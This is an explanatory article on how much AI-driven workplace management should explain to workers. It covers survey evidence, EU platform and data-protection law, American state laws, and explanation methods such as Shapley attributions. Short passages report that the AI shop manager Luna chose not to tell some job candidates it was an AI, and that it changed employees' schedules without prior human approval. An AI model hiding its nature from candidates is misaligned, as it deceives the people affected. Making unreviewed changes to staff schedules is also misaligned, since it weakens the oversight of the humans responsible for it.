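# How much AI managers should explain to workers: overload, gaming and the evidence on explanations

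## What AI managers decide and what they can tell workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do managers' tasks such as assigning, monitoring, evaluating and disciplining work. Examples include a ride-hailing app that offers a trip to one driver rather than another and a program that draws up a café's rota. Whoever runs such a system must decide how much of its reasoning to show workers. Workers who learn nothing cannot tell a mistake from a fair decision. But more detail is not always better, because people on shift have little time to read, the stated reason may not be the real one, and employers worry that workers who know the scoring rule will try to raise their scores at the expense of the work. How much to explain therefore depends on what the software decides, whom it decides about, and what that person could do with the explanation.

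The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses a similar definition in its working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The definition covers tools that do all or part of a manager's task, whether or not they contain AI. The OECD asked over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 such tools, including software that allocates schedules, tracks location or sanctions poor performance. In the United States, 90% reported at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

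This count includes any firm that uses even one scheduling program, and the OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition. Tools that evaluate workers, which workers have most reason to want explained, are much rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), compares three other surveys. One found that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers, another put the figure at 51.3%, and a survey of firms found that only 14.5% use it. No single percentage deserves much weight, because the surveys word the question differently and some count workers while others count firms. EPRS also notes that most current systems assist human managers rather than replace them, so there is often a supervisor between the software and the worker who wants an explanation.

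### Three workplaces

Ride-hailing is the best-studied case. *Rideshare Transparency* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) describes how Uber's software matches drivers with riders, sets the pay for each trip and offers bonuses, such as an extra $25 for ten trips within a set period. The software also sorts drivers into tiers, partly by how often they accept and cancel trips. If Uber deactivates a driver's account, the driver loses the income from it, which amounts to dismissal.

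Platforms for remote freelance work use the same methods of control. *Algorithmic control* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, groups them under direction, evaluation and discipline. In a survey of almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 EU countries, 43% faced heavy monitoring, rankings or points, little choice of tasks, and penalties for poor results all at once. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, cautions that this was a convenience sample, so the percentage does not generalise to all platform workers. Wang also explains that a freelancer who stops getting invitations cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is falling demand, a change in their own profile or a lower place in the search results.

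Ordinary employers now run comparable systems. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed a crew member at a multinational chain where an automated scheduler assigns people to stations. Three people on the same shift could see that one colleague was "always, always at the bar". The crew member guessed that the software favoured faster workers but had no way to find out. Another crew member described the scheduler as a new manager and said a human visited once a week to check that the crew followed it.

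In 2026 an AI agent called Luna began managing Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the AI safety startup Andon Labs opened as an experiment. Luna runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it chooses actions and carries them out itself through email, a phone line and a company card. In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the dismissal as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) gives a less dramatic account. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, though it still issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs staff eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna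 then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

This case supports only tentative conclusions. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup, and Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs, not the agent, formally employs the staff, on guaranteed pay. But the case does show a problem that scheduling formulas don't have. A formula applies the same rule every week until someone changes it. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then acted for months without it, so a copy of the policy would have been a poor guide to what the employee could expect. An honest account of the dismissal would also need to say that the lab raised the question.

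### Who receives the explanation

Workplace AI affects two groups of people that writers on explanation often fail to distinguish. Decision subjects are the people the AI makes decisions about, such as the Uber driver, the crew member and the late shop assistant. They can accept the decision, challenge it or change their behaviour. Advice takers receive an AI's recommendation and make the final decision themselves, like a radiologist who looks at a scan after software has flagged a possible bleed. The radiologist needs an explanation to judge whether this flag is right and can ignore it if it is not, whereas the crew member may be sure that the scheduler is wrong and still have to work the station. Most experiments on AI explanations have studied advice takers, and a format that helped them catch a model's errors may not help someone who cannot overrule it.

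Lee and colleagues give the best recent account of how workers' needs for explanation differ with position. They interviewed 16 US workers for about 90 minutes each: six doctors, five bank staff and five people whose work an AI system scheduled or steered. The doctors, who were advice takers, wanted to know when the software was likely to be unreliable and what alternatives it had considered. Experienced doctors wanted a short signal they could check against their own reading, while trainees needed the longer rationale to learn. The systems gave both groups the same thing.

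The workers under the schedulers asked for something else. The crew member could not have learned why the same colleague kept getting the bar from an explanation of one assignment. Answering that question requires the criteria for allocating stations and a record of who worked where over several weeks. The finding is plausible, but the evidence is thin because only two of the 16 participants were crew members, and the researchers recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers.

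Some people fall between the two groups because they pass on decisions they did not make. The bank staff had to tell customers that an automated system had refused their loans, often without knowing why. In one case, two similar applicants came to the same loan officer through the same circle of friends. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologise. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, because the worker still answers for an outcome that the AI now decides. A human resources director in the study was formally allowed to depart from the AI's recommendation, but had to justify doing so to the team and usually followed it.

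In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who used algorithmic management tools reported trouble following the logic of the software's decisions. Telling workers to ask their manager for an explanation doesn't help them much if the manager cannot follow the decision either.

### What there is to disclose

An invented courier firm will serve to make the options concrete. Each week its software gives every courier a score:

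score = 0.5 × on-time rate + 0.3 × acceptance rate + 0.2 × customer rating

Each of the three inputs runs from 0 to 100. The on-time rate is the share of deliveries that arrive on time, and the acceptance rate is the share of offered jobs that the courier takes. Couriers who score 80 or above choose their shifts first. A courier with an on-time rate of 78, an acceptance rate of 70 and a customer rating of 90 scores 39 + 21 + 18 = 78. That is two points too low, so this courier chooses from the remaining shifts.

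The firm could disclose any of the following, in rough order from least to most:

1. That software sets the order in which couriers choose shifts. The courier learns whom or what to complain about, and little else.
2. The inputs. The courier learns that punctuality, acceptance and ratings count, and perhaps sees the values 78, 70 and 90.
3. The weights. The courier can now see that a point of on-time rate is worth two and a half times as much as a point of customer rating.
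4. The reasons in this one case: a score of 78 against a line of 80, with the three amounts that make it up.
5. The full reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer.

An AI manager may not even tell people that it is an AI. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that the AI manager Luna chose not to tell some job candidates when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them.

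The ladder is only approximate, because a firm can give the reasons in one case without disclosing the weights. For instance, it can tell the courier that they lost first choice of shifts because of a low acceptance rate. Partial disclosure can also mislead. A courier who knows the inputs but not the weights might reasonably take a plain average, get 79.3, and conclude that the firm's figure of 78 is a mistake. Even the weights are of little use to a courier who doesn't know the threshold of 80 and how the inputs are defined. Many couriers would care less about the formula than about whether a delivery counts as late if the restaurant was slow, or whether turning down a job on an icy road lowers the acceptance rate.

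This firm has no fifth rung, because a weighted sum has no reasoning trace. Reasoning traces are available where a language model makes or drafts the decision, as at Andon Market, but the number of decisions is itself a problem there. *On Running a Real Business*, a post signed Luna, responded to a request for logs separating the shop's human decisions from its AI ones. It described dozens of decisions a day, including changes to employees' schedules that no human had approved first. An employee asking about one changed shift would have to find it among decisions such as orders for greeting cards and tinned seafood.

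### What rideshare drivers ask for

The largest body of evidence on what people subject to automated decisions want to know comes from the rideshare study. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues collected 65,377 posts and almost 1.4 million comments from two Reddit forums for Uber and Lyft drivers, dating from 2019 to 2022. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to extract complaints about the platforms' automated decisions, sort them by theme and count them. They found 31,340 complaints about missing, misleading or hard-to-find information. They also met nine drivers for about 90 minutes each, gave them printed screenshots of the Uber app, and asked them to mark what was unclear and what they would add.

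| Subject | Complaints on the forums | What the interviewed drivers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | 11,490 (37%) | The exact conditions for a bonus, and whether it comes on top of fares |
| Fares | 9,083 (29%) | Expected earnings before accepting; distance, time and rates afterwards |
| Task allocation | 7,221 (23%) | How acceptance and cancellation rates affect the trips on offer |
| Routes | 3,546 (11%) | A town or landmark near the destination, and more time to decide |

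The evidence in the two columns differs in strength, because the complaints come from the forums but the requests come almost entirely from nine people in the north-eastern United States. The counts are also rough. When two researchers read a sample of the posts and comments, they found only 55% of the concerns that the model had extracted, although the later sorting steps agreed with human labels 74% and 82% of the time. People who post on driver forums may also hold stronger views than other drivers. The broad ranking is probably sound, since the interviews support it, but the exact shares are too uncertain to rely on.

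Much of the information drivers want is plain fact about the job. One driver described a bonus that seemed to promise an extra $200 for 40 rides but only topped up earnings to $200, so a driver who had already earned that much from those rides got nothing extra. Drivers needed a clear statement of those terms on the first screen, not an account of the algorithm. The largest group of complaints (7,202) concerned how the platforms calculate fares.

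Questions about the algorithm itself mostly concern task allocation. Drivers suspected that turning down trips brought them worse offers later, and they acted on that suspicion although they could not confirm it. One set the app to accept every trip automatically to protect the acceptance rate, and sometimes drove a long way for very little money. A woman who felt unsafe in certain neighbourhoods late at night took trips there anyway rather than risk her rating. If the platform does not penalise such refusals, telling her so in one sentence could have spared her the risk. If it does, drivers have grounds to demand a change, and those in the study did ask that cancellations for safety not count against them.

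When workers get an explanation matters as much as what it contains. Drivers typically have under ten seconds to accept or decline a trip, sometimes while driving at 60 on a bridge. Those paid by the mile and the minute have to work out the fare in their heads in that time, and one said that many drivers, "myself included", cannot do it. These drivers wanted one number before the trip and the breakdown after it. They also wanted explanations of task allocation afterwards, when they had time to think. So on the same day, the same driver can complain about too much information at one point in the job and ask for more at another.

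### What the explanation is for, and who wants it

Workers, unions, employers and researchers all call for explanations, but for different purposes, and a disclosure that serves one purpose can fail to serve another. The simplest purpose is catching errors. The courier may know that a closed road caused most of the late deliveries behind the on-time rate of 78, while the software may have no record of the closure. To spot the problem, the courier needs the inputs and the reasons for that particular decision, and then needs someone to report it to. A courier who wants to improve and get first choice of shifts next week needs the weights, to know which changes would raise the score most. Employers also want couriers to raise their scores, as long as a higher score means better deliveries.

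Fair treatment is harder to check from a single case. One Uber driver in New Jersey had screenshots of two rate cards, one paying $1.23 a mile for pickups east of a highway and the other $0.70 for pickups west of it, at spots that may be less than a mile apart. Either rate could seem reasonable until the driver compared the two. Drivers already compare offers with one another for this reason, and Lee and colleagues argue that people under an AI manager need to be able to challenge its patterns collectively.

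Collective bargaining goes further, since it concerns the rule itself. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the score of 78 doesn't settle whether acceptance should count for 0.3, and a union would want to negotiate such weights before the firm adopts the formula. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, responded to the managers' survey by calling the adoption rates alarming and the protections inadequate.

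Employers and platforms have their own reason to explain, because they want workers to accept the system. A supply chain analyst interviewed by Lee and colleagues complained that staff who ignored the system's output did not see how their work fitted into the whole and broke "everything for everyone else". The OECD expects consultation to make workers more willing to accept new tools. A Finnish survey from the centre-left think tank FEPS concluded that algorithmic management need not harm workers' well-being if they know how their employer uses it. It also found that fewer than half were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt able to influence its decisions. Such a survey cannot easily separate the effect of the information from the effect of working for the kind of employer who provides it. Winning acceptance is also the purpose most open to abuse, because a soothing explanation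 can reduce complaints even if it is false.

Researchers tend to press for disclosure to outsiders as well. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues doubt that platforms will volunteer much, since platforms profit from knowing more than their drivers do. They propose that regulators require public reports covering 51 items. Only nine of these concern the algorithms and their effects, while 24 are facts about rides, such as waiting times and the split of each fare, which outsiders could use to test for unequal pay. The team says it favours transparency, and one member drives part-time for Uber. They also warn that publishing pricing models might weaken a platform's competitive advantage or lead rivals to charge similar prices, and that drivers who know where fares are about to rise might all go there and cancel out the increase. Platforms add that workers could game a rule they know in full. Wang points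 out that the EU's regulation on online marketplaces already allows for that objection. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their rankings but may withhold details that would let people manipulate them.

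## Establish what the law requires workers to be told

What an employer must tell its workers depends on where they are and what kind of business it runs. The strictest rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, which requires companies that organise work through an app or a website to tell workers what data their software uses and how much each main factor counts. Other workers in the EU, such as café staff whose shifts are set by software, must rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and on the AI Act, whose workplace duties mostly start in December 2027. American states generally require less.

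### What platforms must disclose

A company counts as a digital labour platform if it provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The courier firm would qualify if it takes orders through an app, but a café chain normally would not. The rules on automated systems protect self-employed people as well as employees, so a platform cannot avoid them by calling its couriers freelancers. They also apply to software that only supports a decision, whether or not it contains AI, so the directive would cover the courier firm's formula even if a supervisor signed off the scores each week.

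Article 9 requires a platform to disclose what it monitors (including customer ratings), why and how it does so, and who receives the data. The platform must also disclose what kinds of decision its software makes or supports, the main parameters and their "relative importance", and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the outcome. It must state its grounds for suspending accounts, refusing payment or taking similarly harmful steps. All of this must be in writing and in plain language, but the amount of information provided depends on who receives it.

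| Who receives it | What the platform must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | A concise account of the systems that take part in selecting them | Before selection starts |
| Workers | A concise account of the systems that directly affect them | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request |
| Workers who ask for more | A comprehensive and detailed account of all relevant systems | On request |
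| Workers' representatives | The same comprehensive account | Before the platform uses the systems, before changes that affect the work, and on request |
| National authorities | The same comprehensive account | On request |

The recitals, the non-binding introduction to the European Union's directive, explain why there are two versions. Workers get a short account so that it informs them, while representatives and authorities get a long one so that they can do their jobs. This division is sensible, given the evidence that long disclosures confuse people, but the directive sets no length for either version.

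At Andon Market, the AI manager Luna chose not to tell some candidates that it was an AI. Under the rule on applicants, a platform hiring in the EU would have to tell candidates about its automated selection before the selection began.

### Reasons for a particular decision

Under Article 11 of the European Union's directive, workers also have a right to an explanation of any decision about them that an automated system made or supported. The platform may give the explanation orally or in writing. It must also name a contact person who has the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with the worker.

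Workers must receive a written statement of reasons for more serious decisions, no later than the day they take effect. These include suspending or closing an account, refusing to pay for work, changing someone's contractual status, and anything else that affects the essential aspects of the working relationship. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or to do something equally damaging. The directive does not specify how closely that person must examine the case, but it requires that the staff who oversee the system have the power to override its decisions, and it protects them from dismissal for doing so.

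A worker who disagrees with a decision can request a review, and the platform then has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

Article 11 covers "any decision", which may not help a freelancer whose invitations have stopped. The recitals are broader and mention explanations for "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". If national laws or courts adopt that reading, a courier could ask why good shifts had gone to someone else for a month. Article 11 also excludes "business users", self-employed people who sell to consumers through an online marketplace. The EU's earlier regulation on such marketplaces covers them instead, and it allows marketplaces to withhold details that would let people manipulate rankings.

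### What representatives and authorities receive

Trade unions and elected representatives can see much more than any one worker. A platform must give them its data-protection impact assessment, which studies the risks created by its use of personal data, and must seek workers' views while preparing it. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, involve the representatives in that evaluation, and send them the results.

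Before introducing or substantially changing these systems, the platform must inform and consult workers' representatives, who may bring in an expert. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's proportionate costs. Access to an expert could matter as much as the documents, since a works council may receive a full technical description and have nobody who can understand it. The rights of representatives who act only for self-employed people are limited to the protection of personal data.

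Representatives and authorities also receive figures on how many people work through the platform and on what terms. If they ask, they receive average hours and income too. The directive requires platforms to provide a private channel through which workers can contact one another and their representatives. It doesn't require platforms to publish anything like the 51 items that Nagaraj Rao and colleagues proposed.

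Articles 9 and 11 contain no exception for trade secrets. In legal proceedings, courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence even if it is confidential, as long as they have effective means to protect it. A platform that wants to withhold something will therefore probably argue about what counts as a "main" parameter, or how precisely it must state "relative importance". Data-protection authorities enforce these articles and can fine platforms up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

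### Which countries have adopted it

A directive instructs governments to pass laws, and workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their government has done so. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline. Haász (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

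The count is recent and may need correcting. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published a day before the deadline, listed only three adopters, not including Lithuania. It also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. For now, a courier in Milan should have rights under national law that a courier in Berlin cannot yet claim from the same platform.

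### The GDPR and "meaningful information"

The GDPR binds companies directly in every member state, including those that are late in implementing the directive, and covers ordinary employers too. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can give their view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. Companies must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they collect the data and again if the person asks for it.

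Despite the word "solely", Article 22 may still apply to a firm that keeps a manager in the process. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the article broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. By analogy, Article 22 may cover decisions where a manager almost always follows the software's recommendation. The analogy is open to dispute because SCHUFA was selling scores to other companies, while an employer usually calculates its own.

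Regulators have penalised automated dismissal even without the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands had not adopted the directive.

#### How intelligible the explanation must be

The leading ruling on what "meaningful" requires concerns a phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month plan because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and refused to explain further, saying the rest was a trade secret.

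A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the customer could check the answer. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

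The CJEU confirmed in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, available on BAILII), requires a company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet that requirement. So a company can disclose a great deal and still break the law because the customer can't understand it. The company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it.

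The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that one form of explanation that might be enough is telling people how far different data about them would have led to a different result. The Court left national judges to decide whether that is enough in a given case.

The words "actually applied" matter because the customer had received an account that did not match the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference between the two results. The Court did not grant her a general right to see other people's scores so that she could test the explanation. She could check her own data through a separate right of access, but it would be much harder for her to establish whether the explanation of the calculation was true.

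#### When a company pleads a trade secret

Austrian law had generally denied access to personal data where it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance. A company that believes the explanation contains a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment, as published by BAILII, also repeats an earlier principle that the result should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

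A trade secret can therefore justify withholding part of an explanation, but the employer doesn't make the final decision. This protects workers, though enforcing it can take years. The Austrian court first found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and more than five years later the parties were still arguing over what the company had to disclose.

### The AI Act and the 2026 postponement

The AI Act's duties depend on how risky a use of AI is, and its high-risk category includes systems that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, evaluate performance, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly harms them, and of the system's role in it. *EU AI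 Act Article 86*, an online compliance guide, notes that this right applies even where a human took part in the decision, so it covers cases the GDPR may not.

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that the duties for high-risk systems in employment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The third section includes Article 26, so the duty to inform workers is postponed too.

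The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article belongs to a different chapter, which suggests that the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that the right has no practical effect before then. A cautious employer would answer requests for an explanation anyway, especially as the GDPR may require one for the same decision.

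The Omnibus did not change the GDPR's rules on explanations. The title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the three laws it amends, and the GDPR is not one of them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes one link between the Omnibus and the GDPR, a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The Omnibus is easy to confuse with a separate "Digital Omnibus", which the European Commission also proposed in November 2025 and which would amend the GDPR itself.

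The AI Act may not apply to the courier firm. Its definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a formula whose weights a manager chose by hand probably does not. If the firm used machine learning to set those weights, the Act could apply. The Platform Work Directive applies in both cases.

### American states and the United Kingdom

American workers have no federal equivalent of the Platform Work Directive, so their rights depend largely on the state. In Illinois, House Bill 3773 amended the Human Rights Act to require employers, from 1 January 2026, to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The notice need not give the reasons for any particular decision.

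California goes further. From 1 January 2027, regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act require larger businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions, including those on employees' pay, suspension and work allocation. Workers can then ask how the technology reached a decision about them. These rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they let businesses withhold trade secrets. Since 2022, another Californian law, Assembly Bill 701, has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of every quota they must meet and, on request, their own speed data. Warehouse workers may find this information more useful than an explanation of an algorithm.

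Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, was the most ambitious of the state laws. As passed, it entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start to 30 June 2026 while industry pressed for a rewrite, so employers should check the current text before relying on the original bill or its dates.

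The United Kingdom started from the same GDPR but then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows companies to make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. In an EU country that has adopted the directive, a human must decide to suspend a courier, whereas in Britain a human might not be involved until the courier objects. British courts can take the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

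### What the courier firm would have to say

Suppose the courier firm operates in Italy and Italian law follows the directive closely. By the first working day, the firm must tell each courier in writing that software decides who chooses shifts first, and that the on-time rate, acceptance rate and customer rating determine the score. It must also explain their relative importance. It could say that punctuality counts most and ratings least, or it could give the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The directive does not clearly require the numbers, but for a formula this short they take less space than a description.

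The courier who scored 78 could then ask why the first choice of shifts went to others. A good answer would give the cutoff of 80 and the three amounts that make up the score. It could add, in the form the CJEU suggested, that the courier would have reached the cutoff with an on-time rate of 82 instead of 78, an acceptance rate of 77 instead of 70, or a customer rating of 100 instead of 90. Whether the firm must put this in writing depends on whether losing first choice affects an "essential aspect" of the working relationship. It might for a courier who can only work while the children are at school.

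That answer also reveals the firm's formula almost exactly. The courier was two points short, and dividing two by the gaps of 4, 7 and 10 gives weights of 0.5, about 0.29 and 0.2. With a score this simple, the firm cannot give such an explanation and keep its weights secret.

Germany has not yet passed a law implementing the directive, so the firm could resist most of this there. It could argue that a worse choice of shifts is not significant enough to trigger the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and the courier would have to reply that worse shifts mean a real loss of income. The firm's position would be much weaker if it suspended the courier automatically.

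Even the Italian courier may not be told the details that matter most on the road. The directive requires the firm to explain how a courier's behaviour influences decisions, and a court might take this to include how the firm counts a delay at a restaurant or a job turned down because of ice. But "main parameters" could also mean just the three headline rates, and no rule sets a minimum length or level of detail. Until courts or regulators settle the point, a firm can argue that it has complied even if its couriers still don't know whether refusing an icy road loses them points.

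## Choose the kind of explanation

The law mostly leaves the form of an explanation to the employer. The courier firm can publish its formula, show how much each of the three inputs contributed to this week's score, or state what would have earned a courier first choice of shifts. It can also show a comparable colleague's result or have a language model write a paragraph of reasons. A courier could draw a different conclusion from each of these, even if all five were accurate. The firm needs to know what it wants the courier to be able to do before it picks one.

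### The global rule

A global explanation describes how the system decides in general. For the courier firm, this is one line of arithmetic and a cutoff of 80. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, and that is true here. A courier who has the formula, the cutoff and their own three rates can work out most of the explanations below without asking anyone.

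However, a courier can't tell from the formula whether the on-time rate of 78 is correct. Few machine-learned models are this short, either. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that had 941 weights. Printing the weights wouldn't help a student, so a firm with such a model can only publish a summary, such as "punctuality counts most", which may be true for the fleet as a whole but wrong for a particular courier.

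### Feature attribution

A feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. It is a local explanation, which means it explains why the system decided one case as it did. It needs a point of comparison, because an on-time rate of 78 lowers the score only relative to some other rate. Suppose the fleet averages are 86, 80 and 88, which give an average score of 84.6. The courier's shortfall of 6.6 then divides as follows.

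| Input | Courier | Fleet average | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-time rate | 78 | 86 | −8 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Acceptance rate | 70 | 80 | −10 | 0.3 | −3 |
| Customer rating | 90 | 88 | +2 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Total | | | | | −6.6 |

The best-known general method uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the courier's score and the average. The calculation starts with the average courier and fills in this courier's real figures one at a time, recording how far the score moves at each step. It then repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the steps:

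φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all M! orders. S is the set of inputs filled in before input i, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known.

Three inputs can be taken in six orders. In one order, the score goes from 84.6 to 80.6 (on-time rate), then 77.6 (acceptance), then 78 (rating). In the reverse order, it goes from 84.6 to 85 (rating), then 82 (acceptance), then 78 (on-time rate). The on-time rate lowers the score by four points both times, because in a weighted sum the effect of one input never depends on the others. All six orders give the same effects, so each input's average effect is its weight times its difference from the mean, as in the table. Lundberg and Lee give this result for any linear model with independent inputs.

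#### Correlated inputs

They also prove that only the Shapley value satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the contributions add up to the actual score. But *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that there are still several versions, which differ in how they treat the inputs not yet filled in. The interventional version uses values typical of the whole fleet. The observational version uses values typical of couriers who resemble this one on the inputs already filled in. The two agree when inputs are independent but can disagree when they are correlated.

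Suppose on-time and acceptance rates vary equally across the fleet, with a correlation of 0.5. A courier who is eight points below average on one will, on average, be four points below on the other. If the calculation fills in the on-time rate first, the expected score falls by 5.2 points: 4 directly, and 1.2 because a low on-time rate predicts a low acceptance rate. If it fills in the on-time rate after acceptance, the score falls by only 1.5. The average of the two falls is 3.35 points for the on-time rate, and the same steps give 3.65 for acceptance. Acceptance has become the main reason for the low score, although the formula and the courier's figures have not changed.

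Researchers disagree about which version to use. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming the inputs are independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and that someone who wants to change a decision needs the interventional version. In a test on loan data, they replaced applicants' figures with averages, in the order each version ranked them, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the effect of moving an input to its average. Their conclusion is still right for the courier, whose score depends on the formula and not on what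 punctual couriers tend to be like.

The observational version can also credit an input the model never uses. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) imagine a moving company whose model recommends every man and no women, regardless of whether they can lift. For a man who lifts well, the observational version credits sex and lifting equally, because the two are correlated in the data. An applicant who saw that explanation would think lifting mattered. Chen and colleagues see a use for this property. If a forbidden characteristic receives credit although the model excludes it, the model may be relying on a stand-in for it. That makes the observational version more useful to an auditor than to a worker.

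#### Rules that are not sums

Suppose the firm replaced its formula with two requirements, an on-time rate of at least 80 and an acceptance rate of at least 75. The average courier meets both and this courier meets neither. Failing either requirement is enough to make a courier choose last, so the calculation assigns all the blame to whichever rate it fills in first. Averaging over the two orders gives each rate half the blame. This divides responsibility fairly but is poor advice, because a courier who raised only the on-time rate would still choose last.

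#### The comparison group

It is also reasonable to compare this courier with those who only just reach the cutoff. Suppose they average 80, 82 and 77, for a score of exactly 80. Compared with them, this courier loses 1 point on punctuality and 3.6 on acceptance, and gains 2.6 on customer rating. The biggest problem is now acceptance, rather than punctuality as in the comparison with the fleet average.

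American credit law has left the same choice open for decades. Lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons, usually no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that the official guidance lets lenders compare the applicant either with everyone who applied or with those who barely passed. When Merrick and Taly compared a rejected borrower with all applicants, income and credit score appeared to play no part in the result, but both counted against the borrower in a comparison with accepted applicants only. An attribution should therefore name its comparison group. For a courier who wants to know why others chose first, a comparison with those who just reached the cutoff is more relevant, because it explains the two points the courier lacked instead of the 6.6 that separate the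 courier from the average.

### Counterfactual explanations

The form of explanation that the CJEU suggested, what would have had to differ for the decision to come out otherwise, is known as a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues proposed it as a way to explain a decision without describing the inside of the model, since it only requires trying different inputs and seeing what comes out. A firm that wants to give useful advice should look for the cheapest feasible change that flips the decision:

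minimise cost(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 80 and x′ being feasible

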